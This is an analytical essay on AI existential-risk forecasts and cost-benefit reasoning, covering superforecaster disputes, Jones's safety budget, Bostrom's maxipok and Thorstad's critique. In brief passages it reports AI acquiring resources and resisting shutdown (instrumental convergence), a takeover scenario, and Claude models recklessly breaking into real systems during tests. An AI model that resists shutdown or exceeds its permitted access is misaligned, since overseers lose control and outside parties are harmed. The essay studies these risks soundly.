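The groups came much closer on a wider question, the chance that AI causes severe harm within the next thousand years. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) leads with this result, reporting that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe eventually.

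They expect it at very different times. The concerned group put 35% on severe harm before 2100, 3% on the following century and 1% on the rest of the period. The sceptics put 7.6% on the years before 2100, 12% on the next century and 20% after that. (These are medians again, so the sceptics' figures don't add up to 30%.)

Both the concerned group and the sceptics think there is about a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. But they disagree about when AI will replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

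The sceptics gave several reasons for expecting such a long delay. The last few per cent of tasks could be the hardest, as with self-driving cars. Robots could lag well behind software, and an AI without capable robots would struggle to take control of physical resources. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

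They also disagreed about how likely an AI is to develop goals that lead it to kill people. Sceptics accepted that it could, but saw no good reason to think such goals more likely than harmless ones. Concerned participants replied that almost any ambitious goal would be enough, because humans control resources the AI could use and might try to stop it.

This limits the value of the thousand-year agreement. Nobody has a track record of forecasting the year 3000, so these numbers are even harder to check than those for 2100. Someone who expects the danger in the 2400s can also reasonably oppose an expensive measure today, thinking there is plenty of time to deal with it.

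### Do sceptics just know less?

Another explanation is that people who aren't worried haven't learned the arguments. Field's survey tested this by asking the experts how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same intermediate goals. An AI told to cure a disease and an AI told to win at chess would both do better with more computing power, and neither can succeed if someone switches it off. So both might try to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, although nobody gave them those goals. Only 21% of the experts knew the idea well or fairly well, and 63% had either never heard of it or only heard of it.

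The experts' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The other group saw AI as an uncontrollable agent and expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

Experts who knew AI safety concepts were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

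That might be true, but the correlation doesn't establish it or show which side is right. The correlation is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way. People may read about AI safety because they already find AI frightening, or stop reading because the first few papers didn't convince them. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the same AI risk fellowship as Field, so they were bound to be both familiar with the ideas and worried.

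In almost any field that rests on a disputed theory, the people who know the vocabulary best are the theory's supporters, whether the theory is right or wrong.

Field also gave participants one of four short readings on AI, chosen at random. Three were warnings about AI or technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the readings' effects weren't statistically significant. A few minutes of reading is a weak test of whether information changes people's minds. The adversarial collaboration was a strong test, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and could explain instrumental convergence, yet ended with an estimate of 0.12%. Ignorance may explain why some AI researchers are unconcerned, but it doesn't explain why these sceptics' estimate was so low.

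### Different starting points

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two rational people can't disagree about a probability if they start from the same prior probabilities, and each knows the other's current estimate and knows that the other is rational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* identifies the assumption of shared priors as the weak point in applying this result to real disputes.

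The participants did not converge on a probability. They agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that humanity, after hundreds of thousands of years, would be wiped out within a few decades. They expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has. The concerned group found it stranger to claim that humans would remain safe alongside something much more intelligent. Their precedent was the spread of humans, which was followed by the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

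The two groups also had different standards of evidence. Concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Sceptics thought such arguments usually fail in practice, and wanted to see dangerous behaviour first. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the concerned side needs long arguments simply because it is predicting a break with the past, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another reader accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned side's case, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and this one had failed to persuade people selected for their good judgement.

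That is a fair reason for the concerned group to lower their confidence, but a weaker reason to accept the sceptics' estimate, because superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, where it is often right to predict that things will stay roughly as they are.

Two long works from April 2025 develop these starting points into complete pictures of the future. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research. Each generation helps build the next, and progress that would have taken years takes months. By the end of 2027, some systems are far more capable than any human. The scenario has one ending in which the companies keep racing and a misaligned AI kills almost everyone, and another in which they slow down in time to keep the systems under control.

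*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet. It separates inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations change how they work. Diffusion is slow, above all where mistakes are dangerous, because workers have to learn and firms have to reorganise and satisfy regulators. On this view, even a very important technology takes decades to transform the economy, which gives people time to notice and fix problems.

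The crucial disagreement is over whether AI can become powerful before cautious institutions adopt it. If AI research can speed itself up inside a few companies, the caution of hospitals and banks doesn't delay it much, but that caution does cause a long delay if real power depends on AI being used throughout the economy.

In November 2025, authors from both sides published a joint list of points of agreement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will be at least as important as the internet, that nobody has solved alignment, and that AI systems shouldn't be put in charge of critical systems. They also agreed that companies should be more transparent, that governments should get better at tracking what AI developers are doing, and that a secret burst of self-improving AI inside a company would be bad. Both sides expected AI to behave like a normal technology until a much stronger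 system arrives, and agreed that such a system would not be normal if it were built and deployed soon.

So they disagree mainly about whether and when that will happen, and what would follow. Much of the list consists of policies, which suggests people can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on p(doom), at least when those policies impose little burden.

### Has the evidence moved anyone?

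The sceptics' case depends heavily on the assumption that change will be slow, which has been a poor guide to AI capabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a 2025 check of the tournament's forecasts found that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the AI benchmark results that occurred.

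The experts underestimated progress too, though by less on the Olympiad question. This should make everyone doubt forecasts that leave centuries between human-level AI and AI that runs the world. But it is much weaker evidence about whether such an AI would want to harm anyone, and the sceptics already expected powerful AI this century, so they could bring every date forward and still have a low p(doom).

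One of the project's cruxes shows how little a spectacular result can matter. The crux was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving a Millennium Prize problem, an open problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list, or the Collatz conjecture. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%.

Yet the median sceptic said that a "yes" would mean a p(doom) of 0.12% instead of 0.10%. The median concerned participant said 20% if the achievement happened and about 24% if it didn't. Most of them thought it unlikely, and by their own account it was almost irrelevant to the dispute.

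Dangerous behaviour was expected to narrow the disagreement, because sceptics had asked to see it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude AI models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. In an assessment published that September, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

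Each side could easily fit this into what it already believed. A concerned reader sees AI systems that ignored warning signs and attacked real targets in pursuit of a goal, while a sceptic sees tools that did what their testers had asked, on the wrong network, and didn't try to hide it. Rosenberg and colleagues had warned that their cruxes had this problem. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous will take a "yes" answer to mean a frightening event, and someone who doesn't will imagine one that only technically qualifies.

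Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030. Even then, somebody would have to decide how much a forecaster's accuracy about 2030 should increase trust in their forecasts for 2100, and the researchers leave that open.

Some of the sceptics didn't think policy had to wait for an answer. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity, because both were far too high. Under the p × r × L test, the benefit of the same measure would be 25 times greater at 25%, so this sceptic must have been using a different rule. Someone whose limit for acceptable risk is below 1% can act on either estimate.

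## Expected value: weighing the chance of extinction against its size

The p × r × L test applies expected value, which is calculated by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and adding the results. Anyone who uses the test has to put a number on L, the loss if the catastrophe happens. The worked examples set L to 100 but did not specify whose lives it covered.

A sudden extinction would kill about 8 billion people. People who hold a person-affecting view, which considers only how choices affect those who exist or will exist anyway, put the loss at roughly that number. Others also count everyone who would have been born later, a group that could be so large that today's population hardly changes the total.

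### The value of a statistical life

Many governments use a figure called the value of a statistical life to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would pay an average of $100 each to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. The cut would prevent one death among them on average, and together they would pay $10 million for it, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure doesn't measure what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

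Economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people directly or by observing their choices, such as how much extra pay they want for a dangerous job or how much they spend on smoke alarms. The estimates are rough, and EPA (2024) concedes that some of the studies it has used are old and may not reflect current preferences. The current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) is $14.2 million, which the department updates for inflation and income.

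Governments can also stop using the method. Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that when the agency sets air pollution limits, it will count the costs to industry (C in the test) but not the monetary value of the health benefits (L).

### Jones's budget for AI safety

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied the value of a statistical life to AI. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year. Spread over 20 years, it comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. (Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.)

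What people would pay for safety doesn't settle how much to spend, because the money might not buy much of it. Jones therefore models a person who divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. Each extra dollar for safety removes less risk than the one before, and each dollar taken from consumption hurts more. At the best split, the last dollar does equal good in either use, and this gives

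s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V

where:

- s is the share of income spent on safety;
- η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%;
- δ is the risk of extinction;
- V is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of present consumption.

An American consumes about $56,000 a year, so valuing a life at $10 million gives a V of about 180. Jones uses what he considers low values for the other two, an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, and gets 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8% of GDP. In slides for a talk a few months later, he reached the same 1.8% with an η of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%.

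The full model replaces η with more concrete assumptions. It assumes a 1% chance of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

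The table shows how the 15.8% changes when Jones varies one input at a time.

| Input | Baseline | Spending with a lower value | Spending with a higher value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk of extinction | 1% | 8.3% of GDP at 0.5% | 23.2% at 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 5.9% at 20% | 20.8% at 80% |
| Share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove | 50% | 7.2% at 20% | 12.5% at 80% |
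| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | 8.3% at $5 million | 20.2% at $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 16.9% at 5 years | 10.2% at 20 years |

The risk, the removable share and the value of life enter the calculation only as a product, so halving any of them cuts spending to the same 8.3%. But the value of life is less uncertain than the other two. The Department of Transportation's range for it has run from about $7 million to $16.5 million, a factor of less than three. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration ended up a factor of about 170 apart on the risk, and nobody has measured how much of it money could remove. The risk and the removable share, the test's p and r, therefore matter most in practice.

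The best amount to spend under Jones's equation depends heavily on the risk. It is nothing if the ten-year risk is below about 0.24%, and about 46% of GDP if the risk is 20%. The 46% should not be taken literally, because the value of a statistical life comes from choices about small risks. EPA describes its rules as cutting people's risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000 a year. Jones's baseline of 1% over ten years is at the edge of that range, and 20% is far outside it.

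Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen inputs, including a risk from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, where the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. In the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't give an exact figure but that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

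That conclusion seems sound for anyone who accepts a risk near 1% and thinks the money would do some good. The second condition is easy to overlook. In the model's baseline, Americans spend almost $5 trillion a year on AI safety. This assumes that there are enough useful things to buy.

The calculation also takes it for granted that AI will be built. It gives a budget for making AI safer, and it doesn't show that a pause is worthwhile, since the main cost of a pause is the delay to whatever good AI would do. (Jones has a separate model of how much risk faster growth could justify.)

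### Catastrophe prevention as ordinary government business

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, reach a similar conclusion about a wider set of dangers. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics), they put an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade at about 1%. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

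They then propose a package of measures for the US government. It includes developing better protective equipment and prototype vaccines, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit works out as follows:

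1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so the package cuts each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Benefits that arrive in ten years count for less than costs paid today. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the $1.27 trillion shrinks to $646 billion.

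The package passes even under these deliberately harsh assumptions. With a central estimate of the value of life, a discount rate of 3% and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs. The case holds almost as well for people who care only about themselves, since about 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

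The weak point is the estimate that the package would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that all fit our present evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. The claim is modest, but it is a guess, and under the harsh assumptions the package fails if it lowers the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points.

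The package is also mostly about pandemics, which account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion. The AI part is easier to defend on its own, because to be worth $10 billion under the harsh assumptions, it needs only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to kill billions of people could still accept that the chance is that high. A restriction that cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars would have to reduce the risk by far more to be worth it.

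### Adding the people who might live later

So far L has covered only people alive now, or their near descendants. When Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American today, the best level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), includes all future generations.

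Suppose Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the chance of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) then saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives on average, or 100 million. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it leaves out people who might live beyond Earth and minds that might run on computers. It is the basis for his rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe.

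The argument assumes that the value of lives adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. It also assumes that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. People with a person-affecting view reject this last assumption, so they don't count most of the 10¹⁶ lives.

For people who accept it, L becomes 1.25 million times larger than it was with 8 billion lives. The break-even risk in the first worked example falls from 4% to about 0.000003%, so even Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% would justify the measure. Disagreements about p would hardly matter, because almost everybody's p would be above the break-even risk.

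Shulman and Thornley think this argument justifies too much. A government that followed it would have to accept almost any sacrifice by people alive today for a minute reduction in risk. It could pay scientists to abandon slightly dangerous research, build sealed underground colonies to repopulate the planet, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these projects. Voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley instead recommend that governments do what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, and add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future people. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion, which they say could build extensive refuges. They expect this approach to achieve most of what the more extreme policy would, because the most effective measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

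That is a good reason for a democratic government not to base its budget on Bostrom's number, but it doesn't show that the number is wrong.

### Thorstad's reply

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts Bostrom's way of valuing future lives for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. Even if humanity survives this century, it could go extinct in a later one. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to keep the risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many people who want more spent on prevention put this century's risk at 15–20%.

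In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad sets this out in a simple model, which uses different letters from the test. Here r is the chance of extinction in each century, f is the share of this century's risk that a measure removes, and v is the value of one century of human life. Both r and v are the same in every century.

- Surviving this century is worth v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v / r. The terms shrink because humanity is less and less likely to reach each later century.
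- The measure raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r.
- Its value is therefore f × r × v / r, or f × v.

Halving this century's risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. If r is 20%, surviving this century is worth five centuries of human life, and halving the risk makes survival 10 percentage points more likely, so the measure is worth half a century. If r is 2%, surviving is worth 50 centuries and halving the risk makes survival 1 percentage point more likely, which is also worth half a century. A higher p(doom) means there is more risk to remove, but also that humanity is less likely to survive for long afterwards, so L in the original test shrinks as p grows.

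If a billion people live for a hundred years each century, a century is worth a billion lives. If the risk of extinction also stays at 20% per century, surviving this century is worth 5 billion lives. Lowering this century's risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves 50 lives on average, instead of Bostrom's 100 million.

Prevention can still be extremely valuable in this model. Halving this century's risk is worth half of everything humanity will experience in a century, and few policies could match that. Thorstad disputes the claim that prevention is *astronomically* more important than addressing problems like poverty, even when the reduction in risk is tiny.

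The cancellation also depends on counting future people. For people alive this century, the benefit is f × r × v, which rises with the risk, as in Jones's model. Including later centuries multiplies that benefit by 1 / r, which is 1,000 for someone who puts the risk at 0.1% per century but only five for someone who puts it at 20%. So counting future generations increases the estimated benefit least for the people most worried about extinction, as long as they expect the risk to stay constant.

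The problem remains under more generous assumptions about the future. Suppose the second century from now is worth twice as much as the present one, the third three times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2%, but only half as much as the present century if it is 20%. Thorstad also considers a measure that cuts every century's risk by a tenth, which at 20% risk is worth five-ninths as much as the present century.

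### If the danger passes

The best answer to Thorstad is that the risk won't stay the same. Humanity may be in a "time of perils", when it has invented ways to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control them. If it gets through, the risk could fall very low, and surviving this century would lead to a long and fairly safe future.

The table shows Thorstad's calculations of the value, in centuries of human life, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% per century during the dangerous period.

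| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Prevention is enormously valuable if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. If the period is long, humanity probably won't survive it whatever anyone does today. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. It makes sense to do everything possible to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, it makes more sense to enjoy the time that is left.

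If the danger ends with this century, the benefit of prevention is roughly f × r times the value of the safe future. That value no longer depends on r, so a higher p(doom) again makes prevention more valuable.

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Technology made the present dangerous, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic argument that the risk will fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Thorstad replies that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, but the dangers in question come mainly from new technology. Safety research can also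 add to the danger, since a system for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could send one towards it.

These objections are fair, but they don't address the argument that matters most for AI. Some people think advanced AI is both the main danger and the most likely route to safety, because a well-controlled superintelligence could help manage every other risk. On that view, humanity has one transition to survive, which may take decades rather than centuries. Thorstad mentions a version of this argument but sets it aside as too large a question for the paper. The model gives people who expect such a transition little reason to value prevention less.

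### Fanaticism

When L is large enough, expected value can lead to strange choices. Suppose a government can either save a million people for certain or fund a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, the project saves 10 million lives on average, so it has the higher expected value even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing. Philosophers call it fanaticism when tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate every choice.

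One argument for accepting fanaticism proceeds by small steps. Most people would give up a certainty of saving a million lives for a 99% chance of saving 10 million. They should then also trade that for a 98.01% chance of saving 100 million, and so on. After about 2,060 such steps, the chance of saving anyone is about one in a billion. Anyone who won't go that far has to reject a particular step, and it's hard to find one where a 1% cut in the probability reasonably outweighs saving ten times as many lives.

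The alternative of ignoring any chance below some limit, such as one in a million, can lead someone to reject safety measures that together have a much larger chance of success. Suppose there are 10,000 possible measures, each with an independent one-in-two-million chance of preventing extinction. Someone who judged them one at a time would reject them all, although together they have about a 0.5% chance of preventing it.

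The case for discounting tiny probabilities is partly practical. Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance, and in the Persuasion Tournament, changing the format shifted the public's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An error that large would make any expected-value calculation unreliable. It may not even be clear whether a project such as asteroid deflection raises or lowers the risk. Always favoring the option with the biggest number would also give people a reason to exaggerate.

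Discounting for these reasons seems right for governments, even if no exact limit is defensible. Thorstad lists objections to fanaticism among the other possible replies to Bostrom, but points out that they are hard to defend if nobody challenges the numbers. By one estimate, early work on detecting asteroids cost 14 cents for each life it could be expected to save, and it isn't obvious that anyone should turn that down.

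People who dismiss all concern about AI extinction as fanaticism are mistaken if p is several per cent. If p is 5% and a measure halves it, the measure has a 2.5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. In the EPA's example, people paid to avoid a risk 2,500 times smaller.

However, the probability that matters is p × r, which can be tiny even when p is not. Suppose p is 5% and a small research grant would remove one billionth of it. The grant then has a one-in-20-billion chance of preventing extinction. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, it saves 0.4 lives on average, which is worth about $4 million at $10 million a life. Spending $1 million on it would not be fanatical if the estimate is sound. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the same grant would be worth $5 trillion, and paying anything close to that would be fanatical, however high a government's p(doom).

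A small probability can also enter through L. Someone might put this century's risk at 20%, be 99% sure that it will never fall, and give a 1% chance to the most hopeful case in Thorstad's table, in which the risk drops to 0.01% after two centuries. For this person, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 160, or about 1.7 centuries of human life. About 94% of that value comes from a future they think is 1% likely. Many people would accept a 1% chance as a basis for policy, but a one-in-a-billion chance would also supply most of the value if the future were large enough.

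## Maxipok: putting survival ahead of every other gain

If L is astronomically large, almost any real reduction in risk passes the p × r × L test, whatever must be given up to achieve it. Bostrom's maxipok turns this reasoning into a rule of thumb for anyone acting for the good of humanity as a whole. The name is short for maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

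"OK" can cover terrible futures, such as one in which a war kills half of humanity but the survivors eventually rebuild. It also excludes some futures in which humans survive, such as a permanent worldwide dictatorship. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) adds the example of an AI that takes over but conserves humans, as humans have done with giant pandas.

Bostrom wrote in 2013 that maxipok was at best "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion", meaning that other considerations can override it.

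### Why delay costs so little

The argument behind the rule appeared ten years earlier, in Bostrom (2003). *Astronomical Waste* first considers what is lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10¹⁰ people could live around each, it could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean losing more than ten trillion potential lives. Utilitarians, who want the greatest possible total well-being, would therefore seem to have an overwhelming reason to speed up technological development.

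Bostrom concludes instead that reducing existential risk matters more than avoiding delay. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. An existential catastrophe would lose nearly all of the future, far more than such a delay would. Bostrom estimates that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

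A simple model gives the same figure. Suppose that the future could last T years, that every year of it is equally valuable, and that humanity has a chance S of surviving to enjoy it. The expected value is S × T. A measure that raises S by one percentage point but delays the start by d years changes this to (S + 0.01) × (T − d). The two are equal when

d = 0.01 × T / (S + 0.01)

In the model, if the future could last one billion years and the chance of survival is 99%, a delay of up to 10 million years is worth accepting to raise that chance by one percentage point. If the chance of survival is only 50%, the acceptable delay is almost 20 million years. A ten-year pause in AI development is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival by about one in 100 million.

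The argument for maxipok depends on future lives being worth living and on the same assumptions about adding up lives as Bostrom's 2013 calculation. Bostrom thinks these assumptions can be relaxed a little. For instance, someone who values friendship or beauty rather than pleasure can accept the argument, and so can someone who discounts the future slightly.

The word "slightly" is important, though. With a discount rate of 1% a year, a billion-year future is worth only about 100 years at today's value, and one percentage point of risk is worth about one year of delay instead of 10 million. Governments often use higher rates. Assuming a constant risk of extinction, as Thorstad does, has a similar effect.

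Bostrom calculates that, on a person-affecting view, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of the six billion lives of 2003. He puts that loss in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it is very important but doesn't dominate everything else. If new technology could greatly extend the lives of people already alive, they would also have a strong reason to want it soon. They would have to weigh the risk of dying of old age while waiting against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Bostrom worked out this trade-off in detail in 2026.

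### What the rule settles

For people who accept the assumptions, maxipok removes C from the test. If the two people in the first worked example, whose estimates are 20% and 0.1%, follow maxipok, they both support the measure because they think it lowers the risk. They would still support it if the lost growth or the delay to medicines were ten times as large.

Their estimates of p(doom) don't affect that decision, but they matter when money is limited. Someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than engineered pandemics will probably spend the money on preventing pandemics.

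Costs also matter if they affect the risk itself. A pause that caused a deep recession might make war more likely, and a follower of maxipok has to count that. But they can't treat the recession itself as a reason to accept more risk.

Maxipok can justify delaying advanced AI for centuries, but it doesn't support a permanent ban, at least for anyone who thinks humanity needs AI to achieve most of its potential. Losing that potential for good would also be an existential catastrophe, even if too much caution caused it.

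### How much risk, and which policy?

Maxipok sets no threshold below which risk is acceptable. Suppose decades of work cut the chance of an AI catastrophe to one in a million, which most people would call safe enough. Reducing it to one in ten million would still raise the probability of an OK outcome, and with 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, it would save 9 billion lives on average, more than the world's present population.

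Someone who follows the rule could still decide to stop waiting, because waiting has risks too. Suppose other dangers carry a 0.01% chance of extinction each year, and well-controlled AI would end them. Waiting then makes sense as long as each extra year lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.01 percentage points. Once progress is slower than that, it makes sense to go ahead. The remaining risk at that point could be 5% if safety research has stalled, or almost zero if it has gone well, so the rule doesn't set a fixed limit such as 1%.

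The rule also helps little when people disagree about which policy lowers the risk. Suppose two followers of maxipok agree that if AI companies keep racing, the chance of catastrophe is 20%. One thinks a long pause would lower it to 12%, because researchers would have time to learn how to control the systems. The other thinks a pause would raise it to 24%, because only careful developers would obey it and reckless ones would take the lead. Both are applying maxipok correctly when the first supports the pause and the second supports letting the race continue.

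A reader commenting on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, thinks Maxipok's main problem is that people recommend both slowing AI down and pressing ahead as ways to reduce the risk. Until we know which is right, the reader thinks, most other discussion is meaningless. That goes too far, because followers of the rule who disagree about AI at least know what to argue about. Evidence about whether other countries would respect a pause might help settle their dispute, but estimates of AI's effect on wages won't.

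People who worry about AI often share the goal of avoiding ruin but disagree about how to do it. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the world should stop building superintelligence. In *a reply to macaskill on if anyone builds it everyone dies*, a defender of the book accuses Will MacAskill, a philosopher and critic of the book, of wanting humanity to rely on a single strategy. MacAskill answers that this describes the book's position better than his own, which is to try many measures at once. Each side thinks the other's plan leaves humanity more exposed to ruin.

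### Other ways to change the far future

Bostrom argues that survival matters far more than speeding up development, but there are other ways to affect the far future. In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) uses the term "trajectory changes" for lasting changes in how the world develops. Preventing extinction is an extreme example. The US Constitution is a smaller one, because a different group of men could easily have written it differently, and it is now hard to change. Edison's light bulb mostly isn't one, since somebody else would have invented it a little later.

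Beckstead, a philosopher who agreed that the far future matters most, saw no strong argument that preventing catastrophe is always the best trajectory change to work on. Preventing extinction is obviously better than making the future a millionth better, but the smaller improvement might be much easier to achieve. He suggested that better education, science and political institutions could do a lot of good in ways nobody can predict, although he considered the practical implications very uncertain.

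Bostrom replied by e-mail that anyone can make a principle more likely to be true by weakening it, until it amounts only to "do what is best" and the philosopher has "achieved perfect sterility". He added that his principle already covered many bad trajectories, since getting permanently stuck in a radically worse state counts as an existential catastrophe. He conceded that the concept is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and that people need "a more complicated calculation" if they vary continuously between the two.

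MacAskill and Assadi supply one. Let S be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it, counting a catastrophe as zero. An action that changes S₀ to S₁ and K₀ to K₁ changes the expected value by

(S₁ − S₀) × K₀ + S₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first part is the gain from making survival more likely, and the second is the gain from making the future better if humanity survives. Maxipok is based only on the first.

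The main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would cut this century's extinction risk from 1% to zero, but it would also lock in more authoritarian control and make the future 5% worse for as long as it lasts. If K starts at 100, the first part of the formula gives a gain of 1 and the second a loss of 5. A follower of maxipok would set up the government anyway and leave the world 4 points worse off in expectation.

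### One point of survival or a 10% better future

Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two projects. Project A raises humanity's chance of survival, S, by one percentage point. Project B doesn't affect S, but makes the future 10% better if humanity survives. With K, the value of a future in which humanity survives, set at 100, A is worth 1 and B is worth 10 × S.

| Chance of survival | Value of A | Value of B | Better project |
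| --- | --- | --- | --- |
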